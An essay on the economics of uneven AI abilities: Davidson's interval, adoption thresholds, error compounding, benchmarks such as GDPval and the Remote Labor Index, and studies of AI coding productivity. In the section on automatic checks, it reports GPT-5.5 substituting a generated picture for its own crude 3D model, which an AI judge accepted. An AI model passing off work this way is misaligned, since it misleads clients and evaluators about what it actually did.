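An AI with uneven abilities can fall short of AGI and still be transformative. *A Definition of AGI* says that several strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. One could engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, another could run a complex cyberattack on a power grid, and a third could do all of AI research without human help. METR also thinks systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research.

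Developers can also deliberately make a model's abilities more or less uneven. Claude Opus 5 is comparable to Claude Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker at cyberattacks. This is partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training, according to the blogger Zvi in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's reported cyber tests. OpenAI restricts a separate security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

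The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows that a critical ability can rise or fall separately from the rest, but because both are broad models, it doesn't show that an AI could have such an ability without many others. Systems like AlphaFold show that this is possible, but only for clearly defined problems with plenty of data.

### Davidson's interval

Even if a narrow AI comes first, a broad one may follow soon afterwards. In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model for Open Philanthropy to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The model assumes that what an AI can do depends on its effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in software.

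His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. The length of the interval then depends on how fast effective compute grows:

| Annual growth in effective compute | Time for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | 4 years |
| 100 times | 2 years |

Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold a year and could reach a hundredfold, because companies would spend far more on AI once it could do a fifth of cognitive work, and AI would speed up its own development. He estimated that automating 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 per cent about 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, this kind of automation shortened the interval by a factor of about two and a half.

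Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson put the chance that the interval would last less than one year at 25 per cent, less than three years at 50 per cent, and less than ten years at 80 per cent. He warned that these figures were not robust.

One reason to expect a short interval is that a modest increase in an AI's size might add many abilities. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, yet people can do far more kinds of work. Another reason is that a fifth of somebody's job is hard to automate, because the tasks depend on one another and one person usually keeps track of them all. By the time firms had reorganised the work, AI might be able to do the whole job.

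Davidson's main reason to expect a long interval is that AI's abilities are uneven. Machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1700, but inventions like the combine harvester did not bring anyone close to automating the rest. AI could similarly take over tasks with plenty of data and easily checked answers, then make little progress on others. Language models already seemed to need about 10,000 times more computing power to master some tests than others.

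The model accounts for uneven abilities only by making the interval longer. It assumes that enough effective compute will eventually produce every cognitive ability. If long-term memory needs a kind of design that nobody has thought of, the wait could be much longer than we would predict from the growth of computing power.

The difference between the two kinds of AI would matter less if one arrived soon after the other. Suppose an AI that can do only chemistry designs a promising drug, and an AI that can do every cognitive task arrives a year later. The drug would still be in clinical trials, and the broad AI could help with the paperwork, the factory plans and later drugs. If the broad AI took twenty years to arrive, the chemistry AI could change medicine by itself in the meantime.

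This reasoning applies less well to power. An AI that could disable a rival's defences might decide a conflict within weeks, so a narrow AI could have a lasting effect even if the interval were only a year.

Davidson's interval also measures what AI *could* do. If people keep AI under control, he expects its use to grow from a fifth of economic tasks to nearly all of them over about ten years, because firms adopt new technology slowly and workers and governments may resist. AI companies would probably adopt it faster in their own research. So for several years, an AI that could do almost any office job might have most of its effect in AI research.

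## How good an AI must be before broad use pays

An AI that can do a job may not be worth using for it. A translation agency whose program translates most contracts correctly still has to consider what the program costs, how often it makes mistakes and who will catch them.

### When a machine is worth using

Benjamin Jones's model of research includes a simple condition for adopting a machine. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a person does:

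machine's advantage = (*m*/*μ*) ÷ (*H*/*w*) ≥ 1

Here *m* is the machine's hourly output and *μ* (mu) is its hourly price, while *H* and *w* are the person's hourly output and wage. A translator who produces 400 words an hour for $40 produces 10 words per dollar, so a program that costs $2 an hour must produce at least 20 equally good words an hour. Where translators earn $10 an hour, it must produce at least 80. An AI might therefore be worth using in Switzerland years before it is in Bangladesh.

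A machine can meet this condition and still add little. As the earlier comparison of research AIs showed, machines that are only as good value as people add nothing, even if they take over every task. If they are 5 per cent better value, a laboratory that replaces people with them in every task gets 5 per cent more research, but as many people lose their work as would if the machines were a hundred times better value.

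Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this kind of technology "so-so" automation. In their account, automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also lowers costs, which makes customers richer and creates demand for other work. So-so automation displaces workers without lowering costs much. Suppose a supermarket spends a tenth of its budget on cashiers, and self-service tills do the same job for 5 per cent less. Its total costs fall by only half a per cent, which won't create many jobs elsewhere, yet most of the cashiers lose their jobs. Acemoglu warned in *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, published by Project Syndicate, that AI could displace workers in this way without bringing any transformative benefits.

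### How errors add up

Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If an AI gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

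An AI that makes a tenth as many errors can do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. The table assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. People also make plenty of mistakes, but they finish long projects because they notice and fix many of them.

Steady improvement can therefore make an AI useful quite suddenly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually and across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in a few. But in the table, a 100-step job goes from usually failing to usually succeeding when the success rate at each step rises by less than one percentage point.

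METR measures reliability on longer tasks by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent. Both figures were very uncertain, and most of the tasks involved software.

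If Opus 4.5 had run the same small risk of failure in every minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would have been about 93 minutes. Its actual 80 per cent horizon was much shorter, which suggests that it failed at some short tasks because it was poorly suited to that kind of task. The 80 per cent horizon is the better guide for unsupervised work, though few employers would accept a 20 per cent error rate in a job such as payroll.

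### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production is named after the type of rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and the product's expected value depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. A firm can't make up for one bad worker by hiring two more bad workers.

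Suppose a product is good only if ten workers all succeed at their tasks, and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time. About 90 of every 100 products will be good. If an AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time replaces one worker, only about 73 will be good. Even if the AI were free, the firm would save a tenth of its wages but lose almost a fifth of its good products, so it might not use the AI.

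The loss is smaller in a less careful firm. If each worker succeeds only 95 per cent of the time, the same AI reduces the number of good products from 60 to 50. Kremer expected highly skilled workers to end up working together because a mediocre colleague does more damage to a good team than to a poor one.

The example leaves out what people can do with the time an AI saves them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds this to the model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better.

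Suppose a caterer has eight hours to prepare a wedding meal and spends two hours on each of four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it, and the quality of the meal is the product of the four. If a machine makes the desserts, she can spend 2 hours 40 minutes on each of the other three tasks. She will do each of them a third better, which would make the meal 2.4 times as good if the desserts were unchanged. The machine's desserts therefore need to be only 42 per cent as good as hers for the meal to be no worse than before.

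Each further task is harder to hand over, because she now does it better. By the same calculation, the machine must do the second task at least 59 per cent as well as she originally did, and the third just as well. To take over the last task without making the meal worse, it must do it four times as well, since it has to match someone who spends the whole day on it. (The firm might accept a somewhat worse meal at that point, because it would no longer have to pay her.)

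The first figure depends on how much extra time helps. If doubling the time she spends on a task makes the result only 41 per cent better, the machine must make desserts 65 per cent as good as hers. Either way, AI could spread widely as a mediocre assistant long before it could replace whole jobs.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of how many jobs AI threatens are too high when tasks depend on one another, because these measures just add up the tasks AI could do. Partial automation can even raise workers' pay by making their remaining tasks more valuable.

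They also find that it may pay to automate several tasks together when automating one would not. Suppose a day's work is worth $100, and two machines cost $21 each and each make the work 20 per cent more valuable. Buying one adds $20 of value, so the firm loses $1. Buying both raises the value to $144 for $42, so the firm gains $2. A firm might therefore ignore AI for years and then adopt it for several tasks at once, even though the AI had been improving smoothly.

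### Office work and the cost of checking it

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test how well AI does the work of ordinary professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One task is to prepare a quote for a customer who wants to buy medical equipment. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

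For 220 of these tasks, experts compared the AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, although the style sometimes revealed it. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, where experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

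OpenAI's September results for Astra don't include a GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on the GDPval tasks and found that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. This suggests that Astra works more efficiently, but it doesn't show how Astra's work compares with a professional's.

GDPval's tasks are easier than the same work in an office because the instructions contain everything the AI needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

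Someone also has to check the result. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a person, but experts preferred its work only 39 per cent of the time. If the reviewer does the task again whenever the AI's version isn't good enough, the average time is:

AI's time + checking time + chance of rejection × time to do it by hand

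For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The 90-fold advantage in speed shrinks to 1.12-fold. The professional would have finished sooner working alone than with the older GPT-4o, whose work experts preferred only 12.5 per cent of the time.

Trying the AI first saves time only if its chance of success is greater than the time spent running and checking it, as a share of the time the task takes by hand. For these tasks, that share is about 28 per cent. An AI that succeeded 85 per cent of the time would make the work 2.3 times as fast. Even a perfect AI would make it only 3.6 times as fast if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. Once an AI is fairly reliable, speeding up the checking can therefore save more time than making the AI more reliable.

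This calculation understates the case for AI in one respect, because firms often check people's work too. But it leaves out the cost of very bad mistakes. Experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. These failures occurred in just under 2 per cent of all tasks. If each one got past the reviewer and cost $20,000, the average loss would be about $370 per task, slightly more than the $361 it costs to have a professional do the work.

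### Freelance projects

AI does much worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The test contains 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, including product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans, music and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633.

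Three people compare each piece of AI work with the freelancer's version. The AI succeeds if most of them think its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. When the test came out, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects. These were mostly small ones, worth 1.2 per cent of the total price of all projects.

Many of the failures were obvious. One AI submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others delivered files that wouldn't open. Almost half of the work was poor, and more than a third was incomplete. The successes included sound effects for a video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

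Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. On the latest leaderboard from Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 21.25 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83 per cent, a difference of one project out of 240. Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better conditions, because the models now have up to 24 hours per project and can use more than 30 professional programs.

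Whether AI of this quality is worth using depends on its price. The Center for AI Safety capped spending per project at $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If a client tries the AI first and pays a freelancer $633 when it fails, a $50 attempt is worthwhile only if the AI succeeds at least 8 per cent of the time, and a $150 attempt only if it succeeds at least 24 per cent of the time. If the models used their full budgets, the client would roughly break even with Opus 4.8 and lose money with Fable 5, even before paying anyone to check the work. But many projects cost less than the limit, and a client who learned which projects suit AI could send it only those.

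### Why the two tests differ so much

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85 per cent of GDPval tasks but only 6 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that people can judge by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of design, video and sound work, which AI is generally worse at.

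Project length seems to matter less. On GDPval, AI does better on short tasks than on long ones, but on the Remote Labor Index its success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Some work that a skilled person can do quickly, such as writing down music by ear, is still too hard for AI, but AI can finish in a few minutes some programming that takes people hours.

Limits on time and software also affected the early results. Some of the first models had only an hour per project, and their computers ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop. But after the testers improved the software and allowed much more time, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 per cent, so most of the gap must have had other causes.

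Neither score measures how much of people's work AI could take over. Both tests give the AI clear instructions at the start and leave out discussions with clients and colleagues. Brand and Burnham think that even an AI with top scores would mainly change how people do these jobs, with workers spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

### How many firms use AI

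People have taken up AI faster than firms have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached close to 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In census figures, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in late 2025, up from under 4 per cent in 2023, although the survey asked a narrower question then.

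A student can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a firm has to decide who will check the answers and who is responsible for mistakes, and it may also have to reorganise other work. When American telephone companies began to replace operators with automatic switches, the change was at first profitable only in larger markets, partly because the operators' work affected so many other parts of the business.

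The census figure also counts a firm that uses AI to write one newsletter the same as a firm that uses it for everything, so it doesn't show whether AI is saving firms much money.

### Cheap copies, repeated attempts and automatic checks

Those who expect mediocre AI to be transformative can reply that it doesn't have to succeed the first time. An AI that succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts has an almost 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If each attempt costs a hundredth of what a person would charge, all 20 cost a fifth of that. Another AI could then pick out the good result.

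Picking out the AI's good work is difficult. Suppose a checker accepts 95 per cent of good work but also 10 per cent of bad work. If the AI succeeds 20 per cent of the time, 30 per cent of the accepted work will be bad, however many attempts it makes. If the AI succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, two thirds of the accepted work will be bad.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent, so about two thirds of the work it accepted was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the model in the right program and inspect it, which requires computer skills that AI often lacks.

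Automatic checks can still help with simpler faults. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them. This removed the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised the share of comparisons it won by 5 percentage points. But 64 per cent of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86 per cent. On the Remote Labor Index, results also improved when a second AI criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision.

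Having many copies of an AI helps less if they all make the same mistakes. If three clerks each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If three copies of an AI are each as accurate as the clerks but get the same questions wrong, their majority vote will still be right only 80 per cent of the time.

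Repeated attempts therefore help most when failures do no harm and success is easy to verify reliably. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, run tests on a program or try an attack on a piece of software. Repeated attempts help little with a floor plan that only an architect can judge, a contract whose flaw appears in court five years later, or a phone call to a grieving customer, which nobody can make twice. Ordinary office work includes both kinds of task. A program can compare an invoice with the bank records, but it can't easily determine whether a letter will offend its recipient. So repeated attempts are most useful in software and mathematics, where AI is already strongest, and less useful for much of the work on which the case for broad competence depends.

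## How much of a gain at one task reaches the final output

A newspaper article might take a reporter ten hours, six for writing and four for interviewing people and checking facts. If AI reduced the writing time to nothing, she could produce two and a half times as many articles. An even better writing program couldn't raise that number, because the interviews and checks would still take four hours. The economic value a narrow AI creates depends on how tight such limits are.

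### Amdahl's law

Computer designers use the same calculation to work out how much faster a program becomes when one part of it speeds up. They call it Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl:

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Here *h* is the share of the original time spent on steps that stay the same, and *k* is how many times faster the other steps become. For the reporter, *h* is 0.4. Writing ten times as fast makes her 2.2 times as productive, which is most of the possible gain. She could become ten times as productive only if the unchanged steps took no more than a tenth of her original time. Any new work also reduces the gain. Even if the AI writes instantly, an extra hour spent checking its work means each article takes five hours, so she is only twice as productive.

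The law assumes that every article needs the same amount of every step. In practice, people can often do less of a slow step if they do more of a cheap one. An engineer with very cheap computer simulations, for example, can build fewer prototypes. Benjamin Jones's model of research allows for this, and lets a laboratory move the money it saves to its remaining human tasks. If AI and other machines become infinitely productive at everything except those tasks, his formula reduces to:

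largest possible speedup = (1/*h*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

In this version, *h* is the share of spending that went on the remaining human tasks before AI improved, and *σ* is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is 0, the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law. The figures below follow from this formula.

| Elasticity, *σ* | Limit if *h* is a half | Limit if *h* is a tenth | Largest *h* that allows a tenfold speedup |
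|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2 times | 10 times | 10% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 22 times | 18% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 32% |
| 0.7 | 10 times | about 2,200 times | 50% |

An AI that left half of the work to people could barely reach a tenfold speedup if the elasticity were 0.7. At 0.25, the speedup could not exceed 2.5 times, however good the AI was. Economists have published estimates across this range.

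### What the estimates measure

The elasticity of one half (a *θ* of about −1) that Jones uses for research is the median field's figure in a 2019 study by him and Ahmadpoor. Jones reports that they analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and that tasks seemed to be complements in all of them. Their estimate comes from differences between the people on each project, so it measures how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak one. A very fast machine might make up for slow people more easily than that, or less easily.

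Oberfield and Raval estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7 in American manufacturing, the figure that Erdil and Barnett apply to AI research. Young (2025), whose work Jones and Tonetti discuss, found 0.4 to 0.5. Capital in such studies includes ovens, lorries and warehouses, so these estimates may have little bearing on AI.

Jones and Tonetti point out that the elasticity between labour and capital no longer equals the elasticity between tasks once firms can automate more tasks. The labour-capital elasticity will generally be higher, because it includes cases where machines take over a task completely. When wages rise, for example, a supermarket may buy self-service tills. Statistics then show capital replacing labour, but the shop still needs somebody to fill the shelves, and better tills won't help with that. The lower elasticity applies to an AI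 that is superb at a few tasks and can't learn the others, so 0.7 probably overstates how much such an AI would raise output.

Jones also suggests a rougher test, looking at what happened when machines became vastly better at an important research task. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, which he takes as a strong sign of bottlenecks. The test doesn't produce a number, and economists may have since moved on to harder questions.

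None of this evidence measures how well more work by AI makes up for less work by people. Software is the best place to measure this, because AI has changed programming more than any other job and programmers' tools record nearly every step.

### Twice as many code changes at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they are added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

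AI was probably not responsible for all of that. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The effect started at about 12 per cent and grew as people used the tools more.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The simplest comparison, averaged over all months of use, gives a gain of 42 per cent. Two stricter methods give gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

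The engineers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 but 12 per cent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance.

Checking the code became the bottleneck. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote something fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

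These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7 times, hardly more than the number of reviewers. Careful human review was therefore still limited by the number of reviewers, and the company kept this from holding back its output by carefully reviewing a smaller share of its code. Similar habits have appeared among volunteers. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

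Whether the company lost anything depends on what those reviews would have caught. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes within two weeks. These measures would miss a security hole that nobody notices for three years, or code that no one on staff understands any more. He and colleagues also didn't measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

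### From code to apps that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow more than 100,000 developers through the later stages of production. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately.

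The study repeated the analysis with two tools that contain no AI, to test whether people simply adopt new tools when they are about to work harder. One had no lasting effect on activity and the other raised it by 23 per cent, far less than AI coding agents did.

The table shows output at each stage, from first to last. A commit is a saved batch of related changes, and a release is a finished version of a program. Autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool, suggests code as the programmer types. The last column adds agents that write code under supervision and agents that work alone.

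| Stage | Autocomplete only, measured | Autocomplete only, from the fitted model | All AI tools together, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 times | – | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.51 times | 1.54 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 1.36 times | 1.30 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.14 times | 1.13 times | 1.5 times |
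| Releases | 1.10 times | 1.09 times | 1.3 times |

With all the tools, commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. These figures slightly overstate how much of the gain is lost, because the commit figure includes fully autonomous agents, whose effect on releases Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent. Counting releases may also hide some of the gain, since a release with twenty new features counts the same as one with two.

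The fitted model explains how so much of the gain could disappear. At each stage, the programmer combines what comes from the stage before with her own effort, such as testing code or deciding what belongs in the next version. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and her own effort stays the same, output at this stage rises by a factor of:

[*w* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

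Here *w* measures how much a stage depends on the output of the stage before. Demirer and colleagues found that a *w* of about 0.75 and an elasticity *σ* of about 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results. This *σ* gives a *ρ* of −3. With these values, the formula converts the 3.28-fold rise in lines of code into a 1.54-fold rise in the number of files. Entering 1.54 gives a 1.30-fold rise in commits, and the rest of the column is calculated the same way.

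By the same calculation, infinitely fast code-writing would raise releases by only 9.4 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for ordinary autocomplete. Doubling the number of pull requests would raise releases by about 25 per cent, because the gain would pass through only two more stages. So which task a narrow AI does can matter far more than how superhuman it is at that task. Newer agents raised output at the middle stages by more than would be expected from the autocomplete figures, probably because they also help with those stages directly.

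The elasticity of 0.25 comes closer than the others to measuring substitution between AI and people, but it is still rough. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five results, assumed that neither number varies between stages, and ignored the possibility that programmers spend the time they save on later stages. They call the evidence suggestive. AI also tends to write longer code than people do, which would make the first gain look bigger than it is. Demirer and colleagues think this matters less for autocomplete, because the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

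More of the gain may be lost after release. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Total use of new apps did not rise, which suggests that people didn't want the additional apps. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Google's stores for Android apps and browser extensions also received more new programs without a rise in total use.

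Many of the new apps may be poor, or they may be as good as earlier ones but people have no more time for apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also don't cover the software that firms write for their own use, where a small program that saves ten accountants an hour a day could be valuable without any downloads.

Some earlier evidence shows an even wider gap between writing code and getting more done. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of the functions in American Python code, but the number of code contributions had risen by only 3.6 per cent. Their study first appeared in June 2025, a few months after coding agents became widely available, so it provides little evidence about what those agents can do.

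### AlphaFold and new drugs

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the clearest case of a superhuman narrow AI working on an important problem. A protein is a long chain that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the chain's links, quickly and at very little cost.

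How much AlphaFold speeds up research depends on the goal. It does most of the work of determining a protein's shape, but that is one step among many in developing a cancer drug. According to Jones, researchers also have to find a mutation that drives the cancer, work out what the protein does, and learn how chemical changes inside the cell affect it. They then need a compound that blocks the protein without too many side effects, and they have to test it in cells, animals and people.

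Suppose developing a drug takes twelve years, and finding a protein's shape used to take one of those years. By Amdahl's law, making that step instant speeds up the process by only about 9 per cent, because the other eleven years remain. Patients in a trial, for example, still have to take the drug for months before anyone knows whether their tumours have stopped growing.

That calculation leaves out a more promising use of AI, which is to raise the share of drugs that succeed in human trials. Most fail. If one in ten succeeds, a company has to run ten sets of trials for each drug it brings to market. An AI that raised the rate to two in ten by helping chemists choose better compounds would halve that number, even if every trial took as long as before. A gain at an early step can therefore increase final output despite a slow later step, if it improves what enters that step. Knowing a protein's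 shape may help chemists choose compounds, but it doesn't show whether blocking the protein will cure patients.

In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. AlphaFold and GNoME, a similar system for materials, labeled many of the doors, which helps researchers choose which to open. GNoME proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. But choosing a material is often only the first step, because somebody still has to make it, test it and find a use for it.

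Jones concludes that AlphaFold alone does not speed up drug design very much. He bases this on his judgement of how drug research works, without comparing projects that used AlphaFold with projects that didn't. Records of approved drugs can't settle the question yet, because AlphaFold's predictions became widely available in 2021 and a new drug commonly takes more than ten years to develop. Most drugs approved by 2026 therefore come from projects that began without it. Effects on research papers and early laboratory work should appear much sooner than effects on trials.

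### Slow adjustment or a lasting bottleneck

Those who expect larger effects reply that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology. Companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but He and colleagues recall that this raised productivity only once firms had also changed how people worked, taught them new skills and let more of them make decisions. There was a similar but shorter delay in their own data, where output hardly changed when the target was announced and took ten months to double.

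Demirer blames ways of working that date from before AI. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, he recommends smaller teams, with more people assigned to the last stages of development. AI may also take over those stages, as coding agents have begun to do. The data on app use end barely a year after agents became common, and a new app may need several rounds of changes before many people want it.

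This reply is plausible, but it could explain almost any disappointing result. To test it, researchers need data that would look different under a delay than under a lasting bottleneck.

A useful comparison is between established companies and those started in 2026, which have no old habits to unlearn. If new companies that use AI from their first day release far more finished software per person than established ones, the established ones probably need time to adapt. If the new companies also write much more code but release only slightly more software, reorganising is unlikely to solve the problem. The comparison would have to allow for the age of the code, because AI seems to help less with old programs.

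Researchers could also follow the same developers for several years. If releases are only delayed, the increase in releases should keep growing towards the increase in code, even among people who go on using the same tools. If there is a lasting bottleneck, releases would level off, and reviewing and testing would take up a growing share of people's time and firms' spending.

An experiment would give the clearest answer. Jones suggests breaking a piece of research into many small tasks, varying how much of each gets done, and measuring the effect on the result. PaperBench, which tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already divides that work into 8,316 parts that can be graded separately. When Jones wrote, the best AI could do 21 per cent of them.

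A software company could run a simpler version by giving some teams a better coding AI, others twice as many reviewers, and a third group both. If each change alone raised releases by 10 per cent but the two together raised them by 60 per cent, code and review would be strong complements, and buying a better coding AI without hiring reviewers would mostly waste money. If the combined gain were only about 20 per cent, the bottleneck would have to be somewhere else.

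Finding out why use of new apps has stayed flat requires a different experiment, because the obstacle may lie with customers. An app store could pick some new apps at random and show them to more people. If users kept the apps they discovered this way, use was flat because too few people had noticed new apps. If users deleted the apps within a day, faster programming has mostly produced apps that nobody wants.

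For drugs, the most useful figures will be the success rates at each stage of human trials for projects that relied on predicted protein shapes and for similar projects that didn't. Early safety trials could provide some of these figures within a few years, but the larger trials that show whether a drug works will take until the 2030s.
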